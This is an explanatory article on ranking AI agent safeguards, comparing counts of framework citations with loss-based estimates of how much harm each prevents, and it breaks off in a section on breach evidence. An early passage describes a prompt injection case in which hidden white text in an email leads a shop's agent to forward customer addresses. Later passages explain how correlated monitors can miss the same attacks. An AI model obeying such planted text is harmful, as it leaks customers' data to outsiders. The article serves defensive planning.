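# Ranking AI agent safeguards by how many frameworks cite them or by how much harm they prevent

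## What are AI agent safeguards, and what are the two ways of ranking them?

An AI agent is a computer program in which an AI model takes actions as well as producing text. AI agent safeguards are technical or organisational measures that make harm from such programs less likely or less severe. Many sources call them "controls" or "mitigations". They range from a monthly committee meeting to a few lines of code that block a payment. Few organisations can pay for all of them at once, so they need to decide which to adopt first. They can rank safeguards by how many standards and frameworks cite them, or by how much each one reduces expected harm relative to its cost.

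### Agents and the harm they can do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an AI agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The system has at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. A tool is any function that the scaffolding can run when the model calls it, such as searching a mailbox or sending a payment.

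The parts work in a loop. The scaffolding sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and its inputs. The scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats the process until the task is finished or a limit stops it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance for agents, adds that agents work from high-level instructions and with little or no human oversight. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent may already have acted on its own mistake, for example by sending money.

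Take an online shop whose agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. It can do harm in three ways.

The agent can make a harmful mistake even when nobody attacks the shop or means it harm. For example, if the manager tells it to cancel duplicate orders, it might cancel several hundred genuine ones because they were going to the same office building.

An outsider can hijack the agent. Suppose somebody sends the shop an email with a line of white text on a white background, telling the agent to forward the last hundred customers' addresses. The agent reads the line along with the rest of the email and obeys. This attack, called prompt injection, places text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. It works because conventional software keeps data apart from the code that decides what happens next, whereas in an agent natural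 language serves as both, as Mostafavi (2026) points out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. When the security organisation OWASP introduced its list of agent risks, it cited hidden prompts that had already made office assistants leak data, which OWASP (2025) classifies as "agent goal hijack".

A user can also misuse the agent. For example, a warehouse worker with a valid login could ask it for a former partner's new address and usual delivery times, and the agent would cause harm by doing what the worker asked.

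Official documents differ in which of these sources of harm they cover. In October 2026 NIST published ten voluntary practices for handling agent incidents with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor any attacker directed, and that break the operator's rules or security measures. The mass cancellation could qualify under that definition. The leaked addresses would not, because the three agencies count an action that follows from a prompt injection as instructed. NIST's January request for information covers attacks on agents and bad behaviour by models that nobody has tampered with, but not the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.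 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on all three sources of harm, covering attacks against AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

The differences matter because a framework or safeguard can address one source of harm thoroughly and overlook another. For example, even the most careful vetting of the shop's staff would not have prevented any of the order cancellations.

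### Eight safeguards

Most organisations are still early in choosing. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Eight safeguards give a fair sample of what the others might buy:

- A governance committee is a standing group of managers, lawyers and engineers that decides which agents the organisation may run, and on what terms.
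- System documentation is a written account of what an agent is for, which model and tools it uses, what data it can reach and how its makers tested it.
- Logging and monitoring means recording each tool call and watching the record, with software or with people, for activity that nobody expected.
- Least privilege means giving an agent only the data, tools and permissions that its task needs. The shop's agent could open the record of the customer who wrote in, and no other.
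- Keeping untrusted text away from tool calls means building the software so that an outsider's words cannot choose which tool runs or what goes into it. In one such design, a model without tools reads the email and fills in a fixed form (order number, type of complaint), and a second model, which never sees the email, acts on the form.
- Human approval of risky actions means that the software stops before, say, a refund above $200 and waits for a person to agree.
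- Tested backups and undo are copies of data that the agent cannot reach, and ways of reversing its actions, which staff have actually rehearsed.
- Screening of users for misuse means checking who may use an agent and what they ask it to do.

These safeguards act at different points. Human approval, least privilege and the separation of untrusted text can each stop a harmful action before it happens, and least privilege also limits how far the damage spreads. Backups can make it possible to restore a lost database within hours, but they can't undo the leak of the addresses. Monitoring helps only if a person or program steps in while there is still harm to prevent, so NIST, NSA and CISA also ask operators for a way to rapidly block or terminate an agent. A committee and a set of documents reduce harm only through other safeguards. For example, a committee may refuse to give an agent access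 to the payroll, and good documentation may help an engineer find which password to revoke.

Several of the eight are old ideas from computer security. NIST's request for information names least privilege among the practices that organisations have carried over to agents, and lists approvals for consequential actions, tool restrictions and continuous monitoring as examples of measures to discuss. It also asks about the current use of undo and rollback in practice. The October practices, written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, go further. They advise operators to limit each agent's access to what its tasks require, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and expect that agents will often find and exploit any misconfiguration. Least privilege is therefore much harder to implement correctly in every system an agent touches than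 to write into a policy.

### The frameworks that ask for them

A framework is a published list of requirements or recommendations. Seven are often mentioned in discussions of agents, and they differ in what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

Only one of the frameworks, the EU AI Act, is law. It sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, such as software that sifts job applications. According to the European Commission, these duties include logging, detailed documentation, human oversight and a high level of cybersecurity. They do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable, and the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts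 and toys. The Commission classes the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU as minimal or no risk, and the Act adds no rules for these. An agent that refunds parcels probably falls outside the high-risk list.

Two of the seven lead to a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for what the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls an AI management system, the policies and processes an organisation uses to run its AI. Outside bodies can audit an organisation against it, and those bodies have their own rules, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). The certificate covers the management system, not any particular agent. AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, is a standard specifically for AI agents, and a company can have an independent auditor certify its agent against it.

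The remaining four are advice:

- NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, out since January 2023, is a general guide to managing AI risk. It arranges the work under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure, Manage), and NIST is now revising it.
- The OWASP lists name the ten most serious risks in a class of software, with ways to reduce each. One covers applications built on language models and another covers agents.
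- MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with real cases and countermeasures.
- The AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, is a long spreadsheet of control objectives, 243 in its first version, for organisations that build or use AI in the cloud.

The OWASP lists change fastest. The list for agents came out in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and technology suppliers, according to OWASP (2025). A new edition of the language-model list followed in 2026, along with a separate Agent Control Standard, which OWASP (2026) announced in September. The new language-model list moved "excessive agency", the risk of giving a model more power than its job requires, from sixth place to third, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The hardest AI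 security problems*. Prompt injection stayed first even though recorded incidents are limited, according to the headline of Coker (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The list ranks risks by experts' judgement of danger, not by recorded losses. The experts may still be right about prompt injection, since attackers often take time to exploit a known weakness.

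Some documents don't fit neatly into any of these classes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has issued a framework for its examiners that covers governance, documentation, human-in-the-loop controls and performance monitoring. OCC (2026) is written for examiners, but banks also have good reason to read it, because it tells them what examiners will look for.

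NIST has not yet finished a set of controls specific to agents, which matters a great deal for anyone who counts frameworks. It keeps a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, and plans "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance, made by tailoring a standard baseline. Two of the five planned overlays concern agents, one for single agents and one for groups of agents working together. Both are still proposed use cases, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, and the only outline available, from January, is for predictive AI. The October update renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to replace "artificial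 intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the new phrase appears in the titles of documents about ordinary AI systems. In November, NIST also published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and the corresponding mitigations, which is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

### Two ways to put safeguards in order

The first ranking starts from a crosswalk, a table that matches each safeguard to the clauses that cite it in several frameworks. A safeguard's coverage count is the number of frameworks that cite it. If five of the seven frameworks cite human approval of risky actions, it scores 5. The organisation funds the highest-scoring safeguards first. The score doesn't depend on what the safeguard costs or what else the organisation has already installed.

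The second ranking starts from expected loss: how often a harmful event is expected in a year, multiplied by its average cost. With several kinds of event, the products add up:

L = (f₁ × c₁) + (f₂ × c₂) + …

where f is the yearly frequency of each kind of event and c its average cost. The risk reduction of a safeguard is the fall in L that it brings, given the safeguards already in place. Dividing that by what the safeguard costs gives risk reduction per dollar, and the organisation funds the highest figure first.

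The definition includes the words "already in place" because the return on one safeguard depends on which others the shop has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mass cancellation happens once in two years and costs $40,000, and that a hijacked agent leaks customer data once in ten years at a cost of $600,000. The expected loss is $20,000 plus $60,000, or $80,000 a year. Least privilege, at $20,000 a year, would reduce the cost of the average leak to $200,000 and so save $40,000 a year, or $2 for each dollar spent. Human approval of outgoing messages, at $10,000 a year, would stop half the leaks and save $30,000 a year, or $3 per dollar, so it ranks first. But if the shop already has least privilege, leaks cost it only $20,000 a year, approval saves half of that, and its return falls to $1 per dollar. A ranking of this kind therefore has to be recalculated each time the shop buys a safeguard.

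The result also depends on whose losses are counted. Trout and colleagues separate the damage an agent does to its owner's systems, data or reputation from the owner's liability when a partner, customer or member of the public is harmed and sues. Some people who are harmed never sue. The warehouse worker's former partner might be one of them, and a shop that counted only its own losses would put the value of screening its users close to zero. If the aim is to prevent harm, c must also include outsiders' losses.

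NIST's publications support both approaches. Its frameworks supply rows for the crosswalk. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced in October a draft guide to technology risk that urges organisations to express risk scenarios in financial and other terms, so that executives can divide resources among competing risks. The figures this requires are much harder to find than framework clauses. Trout and colleagues expect loss models based on past claims to lag behind agents whose abilities change within months, and they propose that insurers rely on performance tests instead.

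Suppose two organisations run the same agent and have the same fixed budget to spend on the same list of safeguards at the same prices. One buys safeguards in order of coverage count until the money runs out. The other buys them in order of risk reduction per dollar, using the best available estimates. Which organisation is left with less harm?

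## How is a ranking by framework coverage made, and what does the count measure?

To rank safeguards by framework coverage, somebody chooses the frameworks, splits each one into clauses, matches the clauses to safeguards, counts the matches and sorts the safeguards by that count. Every step calls for judgement, and a different judgement can move a safeguard several places in the ranking.

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) sets out its rules for the first four steps in unusual detail. It merges ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into 12 controls for traffic systems whose AI runs in vehicles, at the roadside and in the cloud, so that operators don't have to document the same work three times. It doesn't rank the controls, but its figures show how changing the rules would change a ranking.

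### From clauses to a score

The choice of frameworks affects the count because frameworks cover different subjects. A governance committee fits many clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, but fewer entries in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks. In a comparison of AI frameworks for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, West, Hubbard and Friedman separated operational ones such as ISO/IEC 42001 from high-level ones such as the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety that governments signed in 2023. If the online shop added three high-level statements to its crosswalk, human approval of risky actions might gain three points. Keeping untrusted text away from tool calls would probably gain none, since statements of principle rarely discuss software design.

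Even the number of frameworks depends on what the mapper counts as a framework. An early release of OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* gives the number as 17 in its short description, 20 in its main table and 23 in its list of files on language-model risks. The 17 may be out of date. The main table leaves out three items that are in the file list: a method for anticipating threats, a catalogue of software flaws and OWASP's own testing guide.

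Next, the mapper splits each framework into clauses. Butt and colleagues got 154 obligations: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the EU AI Act and 62 from NIST's framework. They left out eight EU duties that concern outside bodies and official procedures, such as certification and market surveillance, and ten NIST items on organisational profiles and on consulting the people affected. For ISO/IEC 42001, they added 17 clauses from the body of the standard to the 38 controls in its annex. The added clauses cover subjects such as planning, record-keeping and performance review. These decisions are all defensible, but adding the ISO clauses gives extra clauses to risk assessment and documentation and none to, for example, a safeguard against prompt injection.

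Matching requires the most judgement. If a clause requires effective human oversight, one mapper might credit it to human approval of risky actions, another to logging and monitoring, because a person watches the log, and a third to both. Butt and colleagues reduced this freedom with a test of intent. They grouped two clauses only if both concerned the same thing and required the same action. A clause on the completeness of training data and a clause on checking that data for bias both concern a dataset, but they require different actions, so they belong to different controls.

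A match also doesn't show how much each clause demands. ISO/IEC 42001 asks for "documented information" in general terms, while the EU AI Act lists what a high-risk system's technical file must contain, including training methods, datasets and evaluation procedures. A simple crosswalk gives system documentation one tick for each. In NIST's guide to making such tables, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) point out that many mappings do not indicate whether two items are equivalent, whether they merely overlap, or whether one is a precondition of the other. Mappers often do not record their assumptions either, so later users have to guess why a tick is there. Butt and colleagues published their codebook and decisions, but nobody outside the team has yet coded the same clauses to check whether they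 get the same matches.

The mapper then has to decide what to count. In this case, each of the 12 controls draws on all three frameworks, so each scores 3 and the coverage count produces no ranking. Butt and colleagues also regrouped the 154 obligations into eight broader controls, which all still score 3, and into 36 narrower ones, which all score 1 because each draws on a single framework.

Counting clauses breaks the ties, but the order then depends on how finely the mapper splits the safeguards. The first three columns below come from Butt and colleagues, and the last is calculated by division.

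| Subject | Clauses | Controls | Clauses per control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 53 | 2 | 26.5 |
| Incident management | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Data governance | 17 | 2 | 8.5 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Documentation | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Human oversight | 15 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Transparency | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Supply chain | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Butt and colleagues split human oversight into two subjects, designing a system so that people can oversee it and giving them a way to override it. These average 7.5 clauses each, compared with 11 for transparency. Counted as a single subject, human oversight has 15 clauses and ranks ahead of transparency. A mapper could therefore reverse the order by merging two rows, without any change to the systems or to what the frameworks require.

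Every clause in the table also has the same weight, so a binding duty under the EU AI Act counts for no more than a voluntary NIST suggestion, as Butt and colleagues acknowledge. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that the frameworks differ not only in legal force but, more fundamentally, in what they apply to. The EU AI Act applies to a system according to its intended purpose, ISO/IEC 42001 to an organisation's management, and NIST's framework to the work of managing risk over a system's life. An organisation might therefore satisfy the ISO clause on oversight with a company-wide policy and still have a refund agent that nobody can stop, and the crosswalk would show the same tick as if someone could.

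### Forrester's ranking for agents

The clearest published case of advice based on coverage comes from Forrester, a research and advisory company. Its list of controls for agents is called AEGIS, short for Agentic AI Enterprise Guardrails For Information Security (Forrester, *The AEGIS Framework*). In the fall of 2025, Forrester published a crosswalk that matches the 39 AEGIS controls to five frameworks. All 39 controls match NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, while 34 match OWASP's list for language models, 29 match the EU AI Act, and 21 match MITRE ATLAS.

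Fifteen controls match all five frameworks, and 80% match at least four. If 80% means 31 controls, then 16 match exactly four, seven match three and one matches two. An organisation that could implement only five controls would learn from the coverage count just that it should choose them from the 15 that match every framework.

Forrester narrows the choice by counting the individual items that each control matches. "AI governance and oversight function" comes first, with 33. The next four controls, two of them also governance controls, have a little over 20 each. Forrester advises security leaders to start with these five, which it says give the broadest coverage and the fewest blind spots. Governance, risk and compliance is also the first of the six AEGIS domains that organisations are meant to adopt in phases, according to TechTarget's *How the AEGIS framework mitigates agentic AI risks*.

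The claim about coverage follows from the mapping. Starting with these five controls lets an organisation address many clauses with little duplicated work, which may have legal or commercial value. The claim about blind spots would need evidence about attacks, failures or losses, and the published figures contain none. Matches in the mapping can also be loose. A single ISO clause on "operational planning and control" appears 29 times, but almost anything an organisation does with an agent involves operational planning. A NIST item on deactivating AI systems appears seven times, though switching an agent off is a much more specific action and much more useful in an emergency.

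Forrester cautions that controls in different frameworks use many of the same words, although the context can differ significantly. It also sells the advice, and its article presents a Forrester report as the "sequencing plan" that security leaders need, then invites clients to request a guidance session or attend a Forrester conference. This commercial interest gives Forrester a reason to present a table of clauses as an answer to the harder question of what to do first, though it doesn't make the mapping wrong.

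### Crosswalks made for other jobs

Other crosswalk publishers make more modest claims. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released in September, maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. Each row is a vulnerability rather than a safeguard. An engineer at the shop could look up agent goal hijack and find the controls that apply in ISO or NIST. OWASP recommends the crosswalk for such lookups, for finding gaps in coverage, and for turning OWASP's guidance into a security programme.

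The number of frameworks would make a poor ranking. The early release mapped each of its 41 vulnerabilities to controls in 20 frameworks, so every vulnerability had the same score. The frameworks included rules for payment cards, European banks and industrial control systems. A small shop that handles card data has to follow the payment-card rules, but it has no reason to let the banking rules influence its budget.

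*The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) describes a third crosswalk, from Credo AI, an AI governance software company. It links 42 controls both to legal requirements and to 50 scenarios in which AI causes harm or trouble. Its main purpose is to let an organisation document its AI system properly once and use that work for both the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001.

Because the framework includes risks, it allows a count of the scenarios each control addresses, which comes closer to measuring harm. Controls address between one and eight scenarios, with an average of 4.1. A programme of adversarial testing, in which staff or contractors attack the system to find its weaknesses, addresses eight. Eisenberg and colleagues assume that a control has a non-negligible effect on each scenario it matches, but they do not assess the size of that effect, which they call a critical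 limitation. A control that makes eight scenarios slightly less likely would therefore score eight times as high as one that addresses only the most harmful scenario but almost eliminates it.

### What the documents recommend most often

Crosswalks start from a chosen list of safeguards. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started instead from 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025. It extracted every measure that would reduce the likelihood or impact of an AI risk, then sorted the resulting 831 measures into categories. Operational processes such as testing and monitoring made up 36%, governance and oversight 30%, transparency and accountability 21%, and technical and security measures 12%, while 2% fitted no category.

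Those proportions depend heavily on two documents. NIST's profile for generative AI supplied 203 of the measures and a British government paper supplied 170, together 45% of the total. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* supplied 26. A document that splits its advice into many small actions affects the percentages more than one that gives the same advice in a few paragraphs.

Counting documents instead of measures removes that distortion and changes the ranking. The table shows ten of the 23 subcategories that Saeri and colleagues used.

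| Type of measure | Measures | Documents (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Model and infrastructure security | 32 | 11 |
| System documentation | 37 | 10 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 9 |
| Incident response and recovery | 30 | 9 |
| Board structure and oversight | 35 | 8 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 7 |
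| Staged deployment | 8 | 5 |

Data governance ranks third among the 23 subcategories by number of measures. By number of documents, it ties for twelfth with whistleblower protection, which has less than a fifth as many measures.

Risk management is the only subcategory that appears in all 13 documents, but Saeri and colleagues found that its definitions varied in scope and detail. They also cite a survey of AI experts in which 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice in the survey. A ranking by coverage would put risk management first, even though many experts could not assess it. Staged deployment, which means releasing a system to a few users and checking that it is safe before adding more, is much easier to define but appears in only five documents.

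The eight safeguards the shop is considering fit this scheme unevenly. Documentation, monitoring and a governance committee each have an obvious place. Screening users belongs under access management, which seven documents mention. Least privilege and the separation of untrusted text have no subcategory of their own. The nearest is probably "model safety engineering", a mixed group of technical constraints that also appears in seven documents. This is partly because most of the documents concern developers of the most capable general-purpose models, not shops that use an agent to issue refunds.

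Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the counts as a ranking, because how often a measure appears does not necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it. They did not evaluate effectiveness, cost, or how one measure changes the value of another, and risk reduction per dollar depends on all three.

### Broad safeguards and new ones

A safeguard can get a high count partly because it is broad, so the count doesn't establish that it prevents much harm. A governance committee can plausibly be matched to any clause about accountability, policy, staff roles, risk reviews or approval. A design that stops an email's contents from determining which tool runs fits only the clauses on prompt injection and perhaps one on secure software. Eisenberg and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their own framework, where the controls with the most connections were all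 general-purpose.

In a count of clauses, a broad safeguard gets credit for every subject it touches, whether or not it changes what happens there. The shop's committee would earn a point under data protection by putting privacy on its agenda, the same point least privilege would earn by making most of the customer records unreachable. Breadth can still be an advantage, since adversarial testing might uncover a prompt injection, a leaked password and a faulty refund rule in the same week.

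The count also depends on the age of the frameworks. NIST published its framework in January 2023, ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 that December, and the European Union adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Dhiman judges that all three address agents only partly, even with NIST's later profile for generative AI. Forrester's fall 2025 mapping is for agents, but none of its five frameworks was specific to them. OWASP's list of agent risks would have been the natural choice, but it came out a few weeks after the mapping.

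A safeguard that engineers devised in 2025 is at a disadvantage in this count, however well it works. If only two of the seven frameworks often cited for agents, the OWASP lists and AIUC-1, include a new technique, it scores 2. A committee might score 6 or 7 because companies had committees long before they had agents. The low score is weak evidence of the technique's value, since the people who wrote a framework in 2023 could not have considered and rejected it.

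More frequent revisions would shorten the delay, but after each revision, every crosswalk that uses the old text needs repair. Eisenberg and colleagues tested their framework against Colorado's AI Act, which Dhiman reports has since been repealed and replaced. Butt and colleagues' tool lets users add or change individual obligations, but they have not measured how much work an update takes.

### How many votes do five frameworks have?

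Ranking by coverage counts each framework equally. But frameworks borrow from one another, and the same organisations often write several of them, so five citations don't necessarily mean that five experts have separately examined a safeguard and approved it.

In the early OWASP crosswalk, four of the 20 frameworks in the main table come from NIST, three from OWASP and two from ISO. Another entry, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, uses NIST's catalogue of controls. Advice that one framework borrows from others can look like independent confirmation when the frameworks are counted. For example, Eisenberg and colleagues based the Unified Control Framework's list of risks on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, IBM's AI Risk Atlas and the MIT AI Risk Repository, and drew on established frameworks for its controls. Saeri and colleagues then counted the Unified Control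 Framework as one of their 13 documents, alongside NIST's profile for generative AI. Saeri had also helped to create the MIT repository. The Unified Control Framework contains original work, but its recommendations are not fully independent of the other documents in the count.

Statisticians have a standard way to correct for this. Treat each framework's judgement as the true merit of a safeguard plus an error. Let all the errors have the same variance, s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two frameworks. If r is 0, one framework's mistake tells you nothing about another's. If r is 1, they all make the same mistakes. The average of n such judgements has an error variance of

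s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent judgements would have an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that n frameworks are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For five frameworks with r = 0.8, the denominator is 1 + (4 × 0.8) = 4.2, so m is about 1.2. Adding more frameworks of the same kind barely raises m, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

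| Correlation r | Votes from 5 frameworks | Votes from 25 frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the average correlation between frameworks is r = 0.8, expanding a crosswalk from five frameworks to the 25 in OWASP's latest release would add less than a tenth of an independent vote.

The figure of 0.8 is an assumption, and the true value is hard to find. Writing each framework as a column of ones and zeros, with one row per safeguard, and calculating how closely the columns agree would tend to overstate r if the frameworks have any skill. Two columns can agree because one framework copied the other or because both groups of experts recognised the same good safeguards, but r should include only shared mistakes. Separating shared mistakes from correct agreement would require knowing which safeguards work.

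A framework that matches every control does not affect the ranking, even if it was written independently of the others. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework each match all 39 controls, so together they add two points to every score. Their full coverage explains Forrester's observation that every control matching the EU AI Act also matches ISO/IEC 42001, and that every control matching OWASP's list also matches NIST's framework. MITRE ATLAS matches 21 of the 39, so it does far more to distinguish between controls.

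### What agreement is worth

There is still a good case for counting, because some of the groups behind these frameworks have quite different methods and interests. MITRE works from real attacks and OWASP from practitioners' judgement, while the EU AI Act came out of a political negotiation over safety and fundamental rights. When all three include a way to limit or stop an AI system, copying doesn't fully explain the agreement, and part of the reason may be that the safeguard is useful. West and colleagues also found considerable common ground among frameworks that differ in focus, scope and audience.

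To see how much this agreement might be worth, suppose, with invented numbers, that a framework cites 80% of useful safeguards and 50% of useless ones, and that the shop starts with even odds on whether a particular safeguard is useful. Five independent citations would raise the probability that it is useful to 91%. If the five are worth only 1.2 independent citations, the probability rises to about 64%. That is weak evidence, but a shop that knows nothing else about the safeguard should still take it into account. The calculation treats usefulness as a yes-or-no question, so the shop can't use five citations to tell whether a safeguard prevents $3 of harm for each dollar spent or only $1.10.

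Crosswalks are better at exposing omissions. When Eisenberg and colleagues, at a company that sells AI governance software, compared their first 41 controls with Colorado's law, they could match all but one of its 14 requirements, a duty to disclose discrimination by a high-risk system. They had controls for privacy breaches and content policy violations but lacked a basic safeguard, a general process for dealing with incidents, so they added one as control 42. The shop could check its own eight safeguards the same way without accepting anyone else's order of priority.

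The ranking would also cost very little to make. OWASP's crosswalk is free and open-source, and the early release came with a web tool that lets users select the frameworks they already have in place and see the gaps. An engineer could compare the shop's safeguards with several frameworks in an afternoon. A small organisation approving its first budget may have little else to go on.

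## How can the harm that a safeguard prevents be estimated?

An organisation can estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents by listing the ways its agent could cause a loss, estimating how often each would happen and how large the loss would be, and then repeating the estimate with the safeguard in place. The difference between the two totals is the risk reduction. The arithmetic is easy, but good data are scarce because few organisations have had enough agent incidents to measure how often losses happen or how large they are.

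### Scenarios, ranges and simulation

The list consists of loss scenarios, each specific enough for a person to estimate how often it would happen and how large the loss would be. One example is "An email makes the refund agent send customers' addresses to a stranger." "Prompt injection" is too vague, since some injections cause no loss.

Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, is a common way to break a scenario down. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) divides the frequency of losses into how often somebody tries and how often an attempt succeeds. It also divides the size of a loss into primary loss, which the organisation suffers directly, and secondary loss, which comes from other people's reactions, such as lawsuits. These divisions are useful because safeguards act on different parts. Keeping untrusted text away from tool calls makes an attempt less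 likely to succeed, while least privilege reduces the loss if one does.

FAIR separates measures that support decisions from those that prevent, detect or respond to a loss. A governance committee belongs in the first group. To estimate how much harm its committee prevents, the online shop would have to guess which decisions the committee would change and then estimate how much loss those changes would avoid.

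The shop's earlier estimate was that a hijacked agent would leak customer data once in ten years, at a cost of $600,000. Nobody at the shop knows either figure that precisely. It is more honest to give a range wide enough that the estimator is 90% sure it contains the true value. Suppose the shop settles on these, again with invented numbers:

| Quantity | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
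| Leaks per year | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of one leak | $120,000 | $600,000 | $3 million |

A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one frequency and one cost at random from these ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose that double the best guess is as likely as half of it, and so on for other multiples (a lognormal distribution). The middle result is then $60,000 a year, the same as before, and 90% of runs fall between about $6,200 and $584,000. But the average is about $156,000, because a few runs combine a high frequency with a high cost. Including the uncertainty therefore more than doubles the shop's expected loss, even though both best guesses stay the same.

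To value a safeguard, the computer also draws the safeguard's effect from a range. For example, human approval of outgoing messages might stop between 25% and 75% of leaks. Each run uses the same leak frequency and cost to calculate the loss with and without approval. If approval stops half the leaks on average, it saves about $78,000 a year.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Each of its models multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. *Cyber Security Cost Effectiveness for Business Risk Reduction* (Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, 2022) also works from scenarios, modeling ransomware, a data breach and a cloud outage at case-study companies.

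### Why effects don't add up

Suppose approval would stop half of all leaks, and a program that scans outgoing messages for customer data would also stop half. The scanner can help only with the leaks that approval misses. Approval lets half through and the scanner stops half of those, so together they stop 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%, of leaks. Adding the two figures would wrongly give 100%.

Even 75% is too high if both safeguards fail for the same reason. An attacker might write the addresses as if they were order numbers, which could fool the scanner and a tired clerk alike. Let p and q be the shares of leaks that each safeguard misses on its own, and r the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

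p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

| Correlation r | Leaks that the pair stops |
|---|---|
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 50% |

Adding the two effects gives the right answer only in the first row, where the safeguards never miss the same leak. In the last row, the second safeguard costs the shop money but prevents no additional leaks. Two AI monitors built on the same model may be closer to the last row than a buyer would expect from their prices.

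In Murray and colleagues' models, an attack has to succeed at every step, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a malicious email reaches the shop's agent 80% of the time, the agent obeys it 25% of the time, the agent can always reach the addresses, and the outgoing message escapes notice half the time. The attack then succeeds in 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.5, or 10%, of attempts. Halving any of these probabilities halves the total. The third probability has the most room to fall because it is at 100%, and least privilege is the safeguard that lowers it.

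Each figure must be the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded. An attacker whose email gets past a good filter is probably more skilled than average, so the agent may be more likely to obey that email than a typical one. If the shop tests the filter and the agent separately and multiplies the results, it may underestimate the risk.

The calculation changes when an attacker has several routes. Suppose someone can steal the addresses through an email or through a planted web page, and each route works half the time. If the attacker can try both and the results are independent, the chance of success is 0.5 + 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%. Blocking the email route lowers that to 50%, which removes a third of the risk. Blocking the web route as well removes the other two thirds. A shop that assesses each safeguard on its own could reject both, because either one alone removes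 only a third of the risk, even though the pair is well worth buying.

### Evidence from breaches and insurance claims

Ordinary computer security has the longest record of losses, but even that record has large gaps. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide*, explains that companies prefer not to disclose attacks, and that those that disclose them tend not to discuss the cost. Other companies therefore can't easily estimate how likely an incident is, how much it would cost or whether past spending worked. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) similarly finds that governments can't compare interventions to see which reduce harm the most.

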